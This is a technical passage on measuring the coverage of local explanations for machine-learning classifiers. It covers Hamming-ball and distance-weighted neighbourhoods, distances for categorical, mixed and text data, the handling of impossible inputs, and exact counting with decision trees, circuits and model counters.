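The radius also matters earlier, when the explainer searches for a reason. The distance-restricted explanations of Huang and Marques-Silva, like the localized explanations of Marques-Silva, have to guarantee the prediction only for inputs within a stated distance of x.

An adversarial example is an input within the chosen distance of x that the classifier f puts in a different class. A distance-restricted explanation S is a set of features that, when fixed at their values in x, rules out every adversarial example. To rule one out, S must include at least one feature on which that example differs from x. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the minimal distance-restricted explanations are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one such feature for every adversarial example.

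A program that searches for adversarial examples can therefore also find explanations. The explainer fixes the features in S at their values in x and uses the program to check whether any adversarial example remains. If none does, S is sufficient at that distance. Huang and Marques-Silva use the deletion procedure from the previous section, with one search per feature. They tested this on 45 neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five features and 300 hidden units. Earlier methods with the same guarantees could handle only a few tens of units. Explanations took longer to compute at the larger of their two distances because the program had more space to search.

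Another version of their algorithm starts with no features fixed. If the program finds no adversarial example, the algorithm stops and returns the empty set, as it would for Ana at radius 1. This happens at every radius smaller than the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, and at those radii coverage equals its baseline.

The reason may change at larger radii. For Greg, the college applicant in Darwiche and Hirth's example, failing the exam is the only single change that would make him lose his place, so "passed the exam" is a sufficient reason at radius 1. At radius 2, he would also lose his place without both his work experience and his earlier application, so the reason must include one of those as well. The table shows how reasons found at one radius score at another.

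| Explanation | Coverage at radius 1 | Precision at radius 1 | Coverage at radius 2 | Precision at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 4/4 | 4/4 | 6/6 | 6/7 |
| Passed the exam, has work experience | 3/4 | 3/3 | 4/6 | 4/4 |

At radius 2, the exam alone has perfect coverage, but it is no longer a sufficient reason because it also fits an applicant whom the college rejects. At radius 1, the longer reason is still sufficient, but its coverage of 75 per cent makes Greg's admission look harder to explain in general terms than it is, since one fact would be enough at that distance.

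Scoring a reason at a larger radius than the one used to find it is the worse of the two mismatches. Increasing the radius can add adversarial examples but never remove them, so a reason that is sufficient at one radius is sufficient at every smaller radius but may fail at a larger one. It is safest to find and score a reason at the same radius. Huang and Marques-Silva say in a footnote that the choice of distance depends in practice on the coverage or degree of robustness one wants.

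Local reasons can be much shorter than unrestricted ones. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) computed guaranteed explanations for neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take only a few features as input. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the average explanation contained 29.1 per cent of the features (about four) when no feature could move by more than 0.1. It contained 61.2 per cent (about eight) when the continuous features could take any value within their range in the training data. Two simpler search methods also needed many more features in the larger space, although they finished fewer of the 61 test cases.

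The neighbourhood in that experiment limits how far each feature can move, whereas a Hamming ball limits how many features can change, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The direction of the effect does carry over, because a larger ball of either kind leaves more inputs to rule out. With 13 yes/no features and a radius of 2, the baseline for coverage is roughly 50 per cent for a reason with four features and 17 per cent for one with eight. When reasons that hold over the whole input space are scored in a small ball, their coverage may be low simply because they contain features that are not needed there.

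### Weighting inputs by distance

With a ball of radius r, an input at distance r counts fully and one at distance r + 1 doesn't count at all. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) avoid this cutoff by giving each input a weight of exp(−σd), where d is its Hamming distance from x. At σ = 0, all inputs have the same weight, and as σ grows, the weight concentrates on x. They use the weights to measure the errors of explanations, but the weights can also be used to measure coverage. Coverage is then the total weight of the same-class inputs that the explanation fits, divided by the total weight of all same-class inputs.

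With yes/no features, the baseline for this version has a simple formula. The weight of an input is a product with one factor for each feature, which is 1 if the feature keeps its value and e^−σ if it changes. Adding up these products over all 2^n inputs gives (1 + e^−σ)^n. Dividing each weight by this total turns the weights into probabilities, and the result is still a product with one factor per feature:

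P(a feature keeps its value) = 1 / (1 + e^−σ)

P(a feature changes) = e^−σ / (1 + e^−σ)

The features therefore change independently, all with the same probability. A random input from this distribution agrees with x on all s features of S with probability

P(z agrees with x on S) = (1 + e^−σ)^−s

If every input had the same class, this would be the coverage of S. For three features it is 39 per cent at σ = 1 and 68 per cent at σ = 2. At σ = 0 it is 12.5 per cent, the same as for a ball that contains every input.

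In the five-feature example at σ = 1, {1,2} has a weighted coverage of 75 per cent against a baseline of 53 per cent, and {3,4,5} has 55 per cent against 39. At σ = 2, both are much closer to their baselines, with 84 per cent against 78 and 74 per cent against 68. Weighted coverage never equals the baseline, however large σ is, because inputs of the other class always have some weight. With a ball, coverage equals the baseline at every radius smaller than the distance to the nearest input of the other class.

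Unlike the baseline for a ball, this one does not depend on n. That is convenient but slightly misleading, because the neighbourhood does depend on n. The expected number of changed features is n/(1 + e^σ), which at σ = 1 is 2.7 for a model with ten features and 27 for one with 100. The largest dataset in the experiments of Koriche and colleagues has 1,652 yes/no features after preprocessing, so a typical neighbour at σ = 1 differs from the explained input on about 444 of them, too many for most people to call the two inputs similar.

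To compare models of different sizes, it is better to fix the expected number of changes m and set σ = ln(n/m − 1). For two expected changes, σ is 1.39 with ten features and 3.89 with 100. The baseline becomes (1 − m/n)^s, so for s = 3 it is 51 per cent with ten features and 94 per cent with 100. A ball of radius 2 has almost the same baselines, 52 and 94 per cent, so the two kinds of neighbourhood are nearly interchangeable for this purpose.

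The probability of agreement also appears, inverted, in the main bound of Koriche and colleagues. Their explanations are linear functions with at most k non-zero weights that reproduce the model's output exactly at x. For a classifier, the relevance error of such an explanation is the probability that an input it fits has a different class from x, which makes it the weighted counterpart of one minus local precision. It is hard to compute. The fidelity error, which is the average squared error of the linear function over the whole neighbourhood (scaled by a quarter), is easy to estimate. They prove that

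relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error

The proof uses the inputs that the explanation fits. On these inputs, the linear function has the same value as at x, so its error is exactly the disagreement that relevance error measures. The error on those inputs can't exceed the total error, so their average error is at most the total error divided by the probability that an input fits. Since the explanation fits at least the inputs that agree with x on its k features, that probability is at least (1 + e^−σ)^−k.

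The bound is therefore loose when the explanation may fit only a small part of the neighbourhood. With five features, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 2. The bound works in only one direction, because an explanation with a large fidelity error can still have a small relevance error if its mistakes fall on inputs that it doesn't fit.

Koriche and colleagues measured relevance error as they raised σ from 0, where each feature changes with probability one half, to 1.75, where about one feature in seven changes. They explained ten predictions on each of four datasets, with five-feature explanations. The error fell by a factor of about three on Adult, a dataset about income, and by about 1.7 on two datasets with numerical predictions. It did not fall steadily on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. The COMPAS model was by far the least accurate in the study, and they suggest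 that it has little local structure for an explanation to capture.

They attribute the improvement to the smaller neighbourhood, where five coefficients can approximate a model more easily. That is plausible, but for the classifiers there is probably also a simpler cause. As σ grows, more of the weight lies on inputs very close to x, and fewer of those have a different class, so even the empty explanation would make fewer errors. Separating the two effects would require comparing the relevance error at each σ with the share of the neighbourhood in the other class, much as coverage needs to be compared with its baseline. The experiment concerns precision, and a lower relevance error doesn't imply higher coverage.

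The ball suits neighbourhood coverage because it matches distance-restricted explanations, which are guaranteed to hold for every input within a stated radius. It is also easier to explain to a loan officer, who can picture an applicant who differs in two facts more readily than a weight of e^−2. Exponential weights are more useful when there is no natural cut-off, or when a model has so many features that listing every input in the ball is impractical and one has to sample neighbours at random anyway.

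### Setting the radii

A sensible starting point is the distance from x to the nearest input of another class. One can find it by searching for adversarial examples at radius 1, then 2, and so on until one turns up. If the search stops early, after ruling out adversarial examples up to radius 4, coverage equals its baseline up to that radius, and there is no need to count anything there.

The profile should include the radius of the nearest class change, the radius just below it as a reference point, and some larger ones. The largest radius depends on the use. For a loan officer, it might be the number of facts on which the next few files typically differ from Ana's. In a model with many features, increasing the radius by one changes very little, and the baseline can help to space the radii. With 100 yes/no features and a three-feature explanation, the baseline is three quarters at a radius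 of about 9 and one half at about 20. Adding radius n, which includes every input, shows how the local figures compare with the global one.

If the explainer can limit its guarantee to a chosen distance, that distance should be the largest radius in the profile for which the user needs a guarantee. The same explanation is then used at every radius in the profile, so a change in coverage can't come from a change in the explanation. At any larger radius, local precision has to be reported alongside coverage, because the explanation may no longer be sufficient there.

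A baseline does not make scores comparable between inputs, because it does not account for how many neighbours share the class of x. At radius 1, the baseline is 82 per cent both for Ana and for an applicant who has a stable income and low debt but no co-signer. However, "stable income and low debt" covers 82 per cent of Ana's approved neighbours and 100 per cent of the other applicant's.

For Ana, whose nearest class change is at radius 2, a report could read: "Stable income and low debt are enough for approval whatever the other facts are. They cover 70 per cent of approved applicants within two changes (baseline 66), 62 per cent within three (baseline 53) and 50 per cent of all approved applicants (baseline 25)." The report can omit the figure for radius 1 or give it as 82 per cent (baseline 82).

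## Choosing the distance and the set of valid inputs

The coverage figures for Ana count a change to any feature as one step, whether the feature is stable income or a fact the model doesn't use. Hamming distance also counts any change of value within a feature as one step, and it allows each feature to change while the others stay the same.

These assumptions easily fail on ordinary data. A midwife and a fighter pilot are each one change away from a 39-year-old nurse, although most people would call the midwife more similar. If the data record age in ten-year brackets, changing her age to 40 or to 80 counts as one change, while differences within 30 to 39 don't count. A flag for a past bankruptcy counts as much as a flag for preferring letters to email. Changing "employed" to "no" while the job title stays "nurse" produces a neighbour who can't exist. A nurse who loses her job changes on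 both features, which puts her at distance 2.

*Interpreting Categorical Data Classifiers using Explanation-based Locality* (Rasouli, Yu and Jiménez-Ruiz, 2023) points out that local explanation methods usually compare categorical values either by checking only whether they are identical or by numbering the categories and subtracting. The numbering imposes an order that the categories usually don't have.

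### One-hot encoding

Many models can't take a category as input, so one-hot encoding gives each possible value its own 0/1 column and sets exactly one of them to 1. Measuring Hamming distance on these columns instead of the original features is misleading, because changing one feature from one category to another changes two columns and so counts as a distance of 2.

With three features of four values each, an input has 3 × 3 = 9 neighbours at Hamming distance 1, so the ball of radius 1 contains 10 inputs. One-hot encoding turns each input into 12 bits. The ball of radius 1 then contains 13 vectors, but only the original input is valid, because flipping one bit leaves a feature with two values or none. Changing a feature's value flips two bits, so the same ten valid inputs lie within radius 2, among 79 vectors (1 + 12 + 66).

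The other 69 vectors describe nobody, but the model still assigns each of them a class. The table shows how they change the constant-class baseline of an explanation that names one feature's value.

| How one counts | Inputs in the ball | Inputs that fit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, radius 1 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 12 bits, radius 2, explanation fixes one bit | 79 | 67 | 85% |
| 12 bits, radius 2, explanation fixes all four bits of the feature | 79 | 37 | 47% |
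| 12 bits, radius 2, valid vectors only | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The explanations "region is north" and "region is north and not south, east or west" mean the same thing for any real applicant, but when coverage is measured on raw bits, the first has 85 per cent coverage and the second has 47 per cent.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes the same problem in LIME, which changes one-hot columns independently and so produces people with two occupations or none. Patel addressed this by giving LIME one column per feature and doing the one-hot encoding inside the model's own software. The same approach works for coverage, where we can measure distance on the original features and encode a neighbour only when the model classifies it.

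If a table stores each yes/no fact in one column and one-hot encodes each categorical feature, changing a fact adds 1 to the Hamming distance and changing a category adds 2. At radius 1, the valid neighbours of x then differ from it only in yes/no facts. Dropping one column per categorical feature, as statisticians often do to avoid redundancy, is no better, because some category changes then add 1 and others add 2.

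### Finer categories and duplicated columns

Counting original features does not remove the problem entirely, because someone had to choose those features. Recall the lender that approves anyone from its home region as well as anyone with a stable income and low debt. With ten regions, these two reasons covered 31 and 77 per cent of the approved neighbours within two changes. The model treats the nine other regions alike, so merging them into "elsewhere" changes no decision. It does change the coverage. With k regions in total,

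coverage(stable income, low debt) = k / (k + 3)

coverage(home region) = 4 / (k + 3)

| Regions in the data | Stable income and low debt | Home region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (home, elsewhere) | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | 57% | 57% |
| 10 | 77% | 31% |
| 50 | 94% | 8% |

If the lender approves everyone over 60 instead of everyone from its home region, the same figures apply with one age bracket for people over 60 and k − 1 brackets for younger people. The width of the brackets therefore determines which reason looks more general, though whoever chose it probably didn't know this.

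One fix is to weight the neighbours so that splitting a category also splits its weight. Sharing a total weight of 1 among the k − 1 other regions gives 40 and 80 per cent for any k. Population shares also have this property, because the proportion of people who live in other regions doesn't depend on how finely the data divide those regions.

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature. When they replaced exact ages with 12 brackets and kept the classifier fixed, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth for one person in a US census dataset. On a second dataset, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. They warn that a company could use such choices to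 hide discrimination.

Patel's experiment controls for random noise by comparing the effect of bracketing ages with the effect of simply rerunning SHAP. Patel kept a model trained on the Adult income dataset fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bracket before passing it to the model. Across six ways of drawing the brackets, the typical change in age's SHAP contribution was 2.4 to 59 times the change from rerunning SHAP. The ranking of features hardly changed, and the predicted class changed for only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of the 120 people. These class changes matter for coverage because they change which people count as same-class neighbours. With three brackets of equal population, the top one ran from 44 to 90, and the model treated everyone in it as 67. Computing coverage over brackets for a model that takes exact ages as input requires the same kind of substitution.

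Duplicated columns distort the distance. Suppose Ana's file gains an eleventh column, "in permanent work", that always agrees with "stable income". The lender's decisions stay the same, but losing a stable income now means changing two columns. Within two changes, the coverage of "stable income and low debt" rises from 70 to 80 per cent (37 of 46), because fewer applicants without a stable income remain in the ball. The coverage of "low debt and a co-signer" falls from 70 to 65 per cent (30 of 46). If the count includes impossible applicants whose two columns disagree, and the model uses only the original column, both reasons have 72 per cent coverage.

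### Weighted and mixed distances

The simplest alternative gives each feature j a weight:

d(x, z) = Σ w_j [x_j ≠ z_j]

The bracket is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. With a weight of ½ on each of the two duplicate columns, losing a stable income again adds 1 to the distance, and Ana's figure is again 70 per cent as long as the count includes only valid applicants. A weight of ½ on every one-hot column likewise restores the original distances between valid inputs.

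Weights can also depend on the pair of values, so that a nurse is closer to a midwife than to a pilot. *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025) uses such a distance between sentences. The weight for a pair of characters is the negative logarithm of the probability that a writer substitutes one for the other, so common mistakes add little to the distance.

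Someone has to justify the weights. A weight of 2 on "stable income" has exactly the same effect as the duplicate column, so a lender could raise the score of Ana's explanation from 70 to 80 per cent by choosing that weight. It is safer to fix the weights before computing any coverage.

When some features are numerical, the usual choice is Gower's distance, which is a weighted average of one term per feature. *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) gives the formula:

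g(x, z) = Σ w_j d_j / Σ w_j

For a category, d_j is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. For a number, it is |x_j − z_j| divided by the feature's range in the data. For ordered categories such as age brackets, we apply the same formula to their ranks. With six brackets, d_j is 1/5 between adjacent brackets and 1 between the youngest and the oldest. Because g is an average, fully changing one feature out of ten adds 0.1 to the distance, so a radius of 0.2 corresponds to two full changes.

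(It is worth checking printed versions of these rules before copying them. *BELLA* (2023), a local explanation method with its own mixed distance, gives yes/no features a distance of 1 when they match. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) prints the general terms of Gower's distance as similarities, although its simplified formula is right.)

Gower's distance puts too much weight on categorical features. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) explains that a mismatch between categories always counts as the maximum distance of 1, whereas two numbers rarely differ by their feature's full range. In *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024) found that two random observations differ on average by about 0.33 on an evenly spread numeric feature and 0.09 on a very skewed one,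 compared with 0.5 on a categorical feature with two equally common values and 0.8 on one with five. They correct this by dividing each feature's term by its own average, so that every feature contributes equally on average.

That correction suits clustering, one of its intended uses, but it has an odd consequence for neighbourhoods. A yes/no flag that is "yes" for 5 per cent of people has an average distance of 0.095, so flipping it adds 10.5 to the distance, while flipping an evenly split flag adds 2. Any ball of moderate size would then exclude everyone who differs from x on the rare flag. A loan officer might agree that such a person is not similar if the flag records a past bankruptcy, but excluding them makes no sense if it records a preference for letters. Making features contribute equally to the average distance relies only on the statistics of the data, so it can't replace a judgement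 about similarity.

### Learning which categories are similar

Another approach infers how similar categories are from the data or the model. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) describes two versions. One treats two categories as close if the classifier's predictions (or the true labels) are distributed similarly for both. The other compares the remaining features, so two job titles are close if the people who hold them have, for example, similar ages and incomes.

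Rasouli and colleagues take the similarities between categories from a global explanation of the model. For each category and class, they compute an accumulated local effect, which is roughly how much the category raises or lowers the model's predicted probability of that class. In a model trained on Adult, school-level education pushed predictions towards a low salary and university degrees pushed them towards a high one. Replacing each category with its effect turns the difference between two categories into a number.

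They use this number to choose the sample on which to fit a simple local model. Their procedure draws 10,000 random inputs from the frequencies in the training data and keeps the 1,000 nearest to x. To place an input s, it first finds R, the training example nearest to x among those that the model puts in the same class as s. If s has the class of x, R is x itself. With e for the list of effects, the distance is

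D(s) = (number of features on which s and R differ) + Σ |e_j(s) − e_j(R)| + Σ |e_j(x) − e_j(R)|

The experiments used five datasets with only categorical features, a small neural network, and up to 500 explained inputs per dataset. They measured how faithfully a decision tree or linear model fitted to the chosen sample reproduced the network's predictions. Over the whole neighbourhood, the new method's trees had the highest fidelity on all five datasets, and its linear models had the highest on four. On the explained inputs, its trees had the highest F1-score (a combination of precision and recall) on three of the five datasets. The method took 1.71 seconds per input on the Adult dataset, while the three other methods took between 0.28 and 7.94 seconds.

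They also built a knowledge graph for Adult by hand, with facts about occupations, wages and education, and used its similarities in the same sampling procedure. On a second model, the trees based on the model's own effects reached an F1-score of 0.932, compared with 0.844 for those based on the knowledge graph. They acknowledge that someone else might have designed the graph differently.

These results are encouraging for local models, but they reveal little about the effect of the distance alone. The method differs from its three rivals in both its distance and its use of reference points from other classes, and no experiment separates the two. The learned part of the distance may also have a small role. In the Adult model, the effects of education ranged from about −0.2 to 0.2, so two levels differ by at most about 0.4, while any mismatch adds 1 to the first term. The learned effects therefore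 probably matter mostly for ranking inputs with equal numbers of mismatches.

For coverage, a distance taken from the model is also somewhat circular, because the model being examined determines which inputs count as similar. Two models would have different balls around the same applicant, so their scores would not be comparable. *EXPLAN*, an earlier method by Rasouli and Yu, builds in this dependence more directly. When a generated neighbour differs from x on a feature but the two values contribute similarly to the prediction, the method resets the neighbour's value to that of x. This discards the neighbours that would show the feature can change without affecting the decision. A distance based on the other features avoids the circularity but needs a dataset large enough to describe every category.

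### Text

A text is a list of words, so Hamming distance applies if each position is a feature. Substituting one word is one change. Inserting a word makes the text longer, which leaves the distance undefined because, as *An Algorithmic Bridge Between Hamming and Levenshtein Distances* (2022) notes, Hamming distance requires equal lengths. A shift can make the distance large even when the lengths are equal. If one drops the first word of a text and adds a word at the end, the two texts may differ at every position, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Their Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, is only 2.

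*CERT-ED* (2024) uses such edits to define the neighbourhood of a text when certifying that a classifier's answer is stable. Coverage could use the same neighbourhood, but the test of fit would have to change. An explanation such as "the fourth word is 'not'" stops fitting if a word is inserted at the start, so the condition should be that the text contains "not" anywhere.

Explanation methods usually avoid the problem by deleting words. Each word of x becomes a yes/no feature, present or absent, so all the formulas for yes/no features apply. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word at once. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) show in *A Sea of Words* that the standard software for Anchors replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder for unknown words, independently and with probability one half. On a 20-word review with a two-word rule, the average neighbour has nine words replaced,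 so it is hardly local. The original description of Anchors proposed substituting words of the same part of speech instead.

Substitution gives more natural texts than deletion, but far more of them. A ten-word sentence has ten neighbours with one word deleted and, with a dictionary of 30,000 words, 299,990 with one word substituted, most of them nonsense. Someone has to choose the plausible substitutes, and that choice helps define the neighbourhood.

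In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) generate nearby inputs by masking some words and asking a language model to fill the gaps, leaving the other words unchanged. On 150 texts from three datasets, their explanations scored 34 to 135 per cent higher than LIME's on agreement with the words that people had marked as important. Fluent neighbours therefore seem to help, although agreement with people does not prove that an explanation reflects the classifier. However, their sample is unsuitable for measuring coverage. They ask for half of the texts to keep the predicted class and half to change it, so the instructions largely determine which same-class neighbours appear.

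### Removing impossible inputs

Let C be the set of inputs that can exist. Restricting the count to C affects both parts of the ratio:

coverage(S) = |{z in B ∩ C : f(z) = f(x) and z agrees with x on S}| / |{z in B ∩ C : f(z) = f(x)}|

Coverage rises if the explanation fits a smaller share of the removed same-class inputs than of all same-class inputs, and falls if it fits a larger share. The restriction can therefore change which of two explanations has higher coverage.

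Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a premium account, or who has both a stable income and low debt. One applicant has all three, and the radius is 2. If every combination is possible, five inputs in the ball are approved. "Premium account" fits four of them, and "stable income and low debt" fits two.

Now suppose the bank opens premium accounts only for people with a stable income and low debt. Three of the five approved combinations are then impossible, because they include a premium account but lack a stable income, low debt or both. The remaining two are the applicant's own combination and the one with a stable income and low debt but no premium account.

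| Explanation | All combinations | Possible applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| Premium account | 4/5 (80%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Stable income and low debt | 2/5 (40%) | 2/2 (100%) |

The second column of figures is more useful to a loan officer. It shows that the premium account is only a sign of the other two facts, and that those facts also explain why people without a premium account are approved.

Removing inputs can also create reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Cooper and Amgoud give an abstract case, restated here with their pregnancy example. A model outputs 1 if a person is not pregnant, regardless of sex. Once the count excludes pregnant men, "is a man" guarantees the output, so it counts as a sufficient reason. Its local precision at radius 1 rises from 1/2 to 1. Its coverage stays at 50 per cent, while "is not pregnant" covers 100 per cent, so the coverage score helps identify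 the spurious reason.

### Whether unrealistic inputs should count

Some inputs are impossible by definition, such as a person with two values for the same feature, and there is no reason to count them. Researchers disagree about whether to count inputs that the model can process but that break a real-world rule or look nothing like the data. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) calls the choice between following the model and following the data "highly debated".

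Critics of unrealistic inputs argue that the model's outputs on them mean little because the model was not trained on such inputs and its behaviour there is extrapolation, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts it. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) tested the effect of using unrealistic inputs on synthetic data with known correct explanations. A quarter of the explanations calculated with these inputs were wrong when the data had minimal noise, and two thirds were wrong at a higher noise level. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, found that two methods that learn decision trees from generated neighbours produced "phantom branches", rules that apply to no real example.

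Unrealistic inputs also make explanations easy to manipulate. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) cites an experiment in which researchers changed a model only on unrealistic inputs, which altered its explanations. Coverage can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose the bank deletes its rule about premium accounts and approves only people with a stable income and low debt. No possible applicant gets a different decision, since everyone with a premium account has both. But if coverage is counted over all combinations, "premium account" falls from 80 to 50 per cent and "stable income and low debt" rises from 40 to 100, which reverses the ranking of the two explanations.

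That example also provides the best argument for including impossible inputs. The two models differ, but only on impossible applicants. An auditor would want to know about the rule for premium accounts because it would matter if the bank offered the accounts to everyone or a clerk ticked the wrong box. Including impossible inputs may also do less harm in practice than critics fear. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber warns that unrealistic samples near x could distort LIME's local model, but he reports no such problem in his own experiments. He attributes this to most models behaving smoothly where data are sparse.

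Known rules for valid inputs, such as the bank's conditions for a premium account, are easy to apply, but it is much harder to define which inputs are realistic. That usually requires training a second model to recognize plausible inputs, and someone then has to validate it. Such a model may also reject unusual but possible people, such as a 19-year-old with a doctorate, who are as entitled to a correct explanation as anyone else.

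I think the purpose of the explanation should decide which inputs count. For a loan officer, the count should exclude applicants who break a known rule but keep those who are merely rare, perhaps with less weight. For an audit of the model, it should include every input the model can process. If the two figures differ a lot, a report should give both: "A premium account is enough for approval. It covers 80 per cent of the approved combinations within two changes, but only 50 per cent of those that can occur under the bank's current rules."

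## Computing coverage exactly

Computing neighbourhood coverage requires counting the same-class neighbours and how many of them also fit the explanation. For a small ball, running the model on every input in it gives both counts. Larger balls require a method that uses the model's structure, and for some kinds of model, an efficient exact method almost certainly doesn't exist.

### Listing every neighbour

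The simplest method runs the model on each input in the ball and records the predicted class and the features that differ from x. An input fits S if none of the changed features is in S. One pass through the ball therefore gives the coverage of every explanation of x, at every radius up to r.

For a fixed radius r, the number of inputs in the ball grows roughly as n^r, where n is the number of features. Going from 100 to 200 yes/no features makes a ball of radius 5 about 33 times larger. The ball grows even faster with the radius, as can be seen from the sizes for 100 features.

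| Radius | Inputs in the ball | Time at a million predictions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 166,751 | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 79 seconds |
| 6 | 1.27 billion | 21 minutes |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 7 months |
| 20 | 7 × 10^20 | 22 million years |

A radius of about 20, where the baseline for a three-feature explanation reaches one half, is therefore out of reach.

Grouping inputs requires far fewer predictions when the model ignores some features. Only three of Ana's ten facts matter. If she keeps all three, up to two of the other seven can change, which gives V(7,2) = 29 approved applicants. If she loses one of the three, at most one of the other seven can change, which gives 3 × V(7,1) = 24 more. If she loses two, the lender rejects her. The total is 53, as before, but grouping takes seven predictions instead of 56.

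### Decision trees

A decision tree does this grouping automatically. All inputs that reach a given leaf have the same values on the features tested along its path and get the same class.

Suppose the features are yes/no, the path to a leaf fixes t of them, and k of those t values differ from the values in x. Every input at that leaf differs from x on those k features, so it is in the ball if it differs on at most r − k of the n − t features that the path doesn't test. The leaf therefore contains V(n − t, r − k) inputs from the ball, or none if k is greater than r. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so adding these counts over the leaves that have the class of x gives N, the number of same-class neighbours.

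To count the neighbours that fit S, we drop every leaf whose path changes a feature in S. At the remaining leaves, the features in S must keep their values, so only features outside both the path and S can vary. If the path and S together contain u distinct features, the leaf contributes V(n − u, r − k).

The five-feature example is easy to write as a tree. The tree tests feature 1 and then, if it is 1, feature 2. If both are 1, the class is 1. As soon as either is 0, the tree tests features 3, 4 and 5 and assigns class 1 only if all three are 1. For x = 11111 and radius 2, the three leaves with class 1 give these counts:

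| Path to the leaf | t | k | Inputs in the ball | Fit {1,2} | Fit {3,4,5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 = z2 = 1 | 2 | 0 | V(3,2) = 7 | V(3,2) = 7 | V(0,2) = 1 |
| z1 = 1, z2 = 0, z3 = z4 = z5 = 1 | 5 | 1 | V(0,1) = 1 | 0 | V(0,1) = 1 |
| z1 = 0, z3 = z4 = z5 = 1 | 4 | 1 | V(1,1) = 2 | 0 | V(1,1) = 2 |
| Total | | | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The coverages are 7/10 and 4/10, the same as by hand. The six leaves with class 0 hold one input each, which brings the total to 16, the size of the ball. This is a useful check on any program that implements the formula.

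The amount of work depends on the number of leaves and hardly at all on the radius. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and 100 features, each count is a sum of at most 1,000 terms, even at radius 20.

A small extension gives the whole coverage profile and handles features with more than two values. Give each feature a factor in a variable y, whose exponent counts changes. The factor is 1 if the feature must keep its value, y if it must change, and 1 + y if it can do either. Multiplying the factors for a leaf gives y^k (1 + y)^(n − t), and adding up the three leaves above gives

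1 + 5y + 4y² + y³

These coefficients are the numbers of same-class inputs at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3. For the inputs that fit {1,2}, the polynomial is 1 + 3y + 3y² + y³. Dividing the second set of coefficients by the first gives the shell coverages reported earlier.

If a feature has more than two values, its factor is a + by, where a is 1 if the path allows the value in x and 0 otherwise, and b is the number of other values the path allows. For a feature in S, b is 0. For the lender with ten regions, the region's factor is 1 at the leaf for the home region and 9y at the branch for the others. The two groups of approved applicants then contain 4 and 9 inputs within radius 2, which matches the earlier total of 13. Replacing y with e^−σ gives total weights instead of counts, so the same calculation works for coverage weighted by distance.

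### Circuits and linear models

The formula does not extend to random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, so a forest of 100 trees with 30 leaves each has up to 30^100 combinations of leaves to consider.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists several types of logical circuit whose satisfying inputs a program can count in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. The most general of these is the d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form), which combines features and their negations with AND and OR gates under two restrictions. The branches of an AND gate share no features, so the program can multiply their counts, and the branches of an OR gate are never true together, so it can add their counts.

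The polynomials work here too. A feature value that agrees with x becomes 1, the opposite value becomes y, and the program multiplies at AND gates and adds at OR gates. A branch of an OR gate needs an extra factor of 1 + y for each feature that it omits but another branch includes. In the five-feature example, an input is in class 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if they are not both 1 but features 3, 4 and 5 are all 1. The first condition gives (1 + y)³ and the second gives 2y + y². Their sum is the same polynomial as for the tree. Getting the model into this form is difficult because the conversion can make it exponentially larger.

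Linear classifiers, which add up a score for each feature and compare the total with a threshold, also allow exact counting if the scores are whole numbers of moderate size. A program can process the features one at a time, keeping a table of how many inputs have each combination of total score and number of changed features. The table grows with the range of possible totals, so scores with many decimal places need rounding, and the count is then exact only for the rounded model.

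### Encoding any model as a formula

For other models over discrete features, one can write the model as a logical formula. The formula has a variable for each feature and is true when the model gives the class of x. A second condition requires at least n − r features to keep their values, which limits the solutions to the ball. A program called a model counter then counts the true/false assignments that satisfy both conditions. Fixing the variables in S and counting again gives the numerator.

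Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of distance condition in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*. They study classifiers that give an input the majority class of its k closest training examples in Hamming distance. For k = 1, they write a formula whose solutions are the inputs classified differently from x, and use a solver to search for the one nearest to x.

A counter that reuses a formula like this has to count only distinct settings of the feature variables, or it can count the same input more than once. Their formula has an extra variable for each training example of the other class, which can be true only if that example is closer to the new input than every example of x's class. If three training examples meet this condition, at least one of their variables must be true and the others can be true or false, so the same input satisfies the formula in seven ways.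 This doesn't matter to a solver looking for one solution, but a counter that included the extra variables would count the input seven times.

### Why exact counting is hard

Any logical formula with n variables can be treated as a classifier. When r = n, the ball contains every input, and the number of inputs in class 1 is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. A fast method for finding N would therefore count the satisfying assignments of any formula. Counting them is the standard example of a #P-complete problem, and researchers generally believe it is much harder than finding a single one. Computing only the ratio is no easier, because the explanation that names every feature has a coverage of 1/N, and N can be calculated from that.

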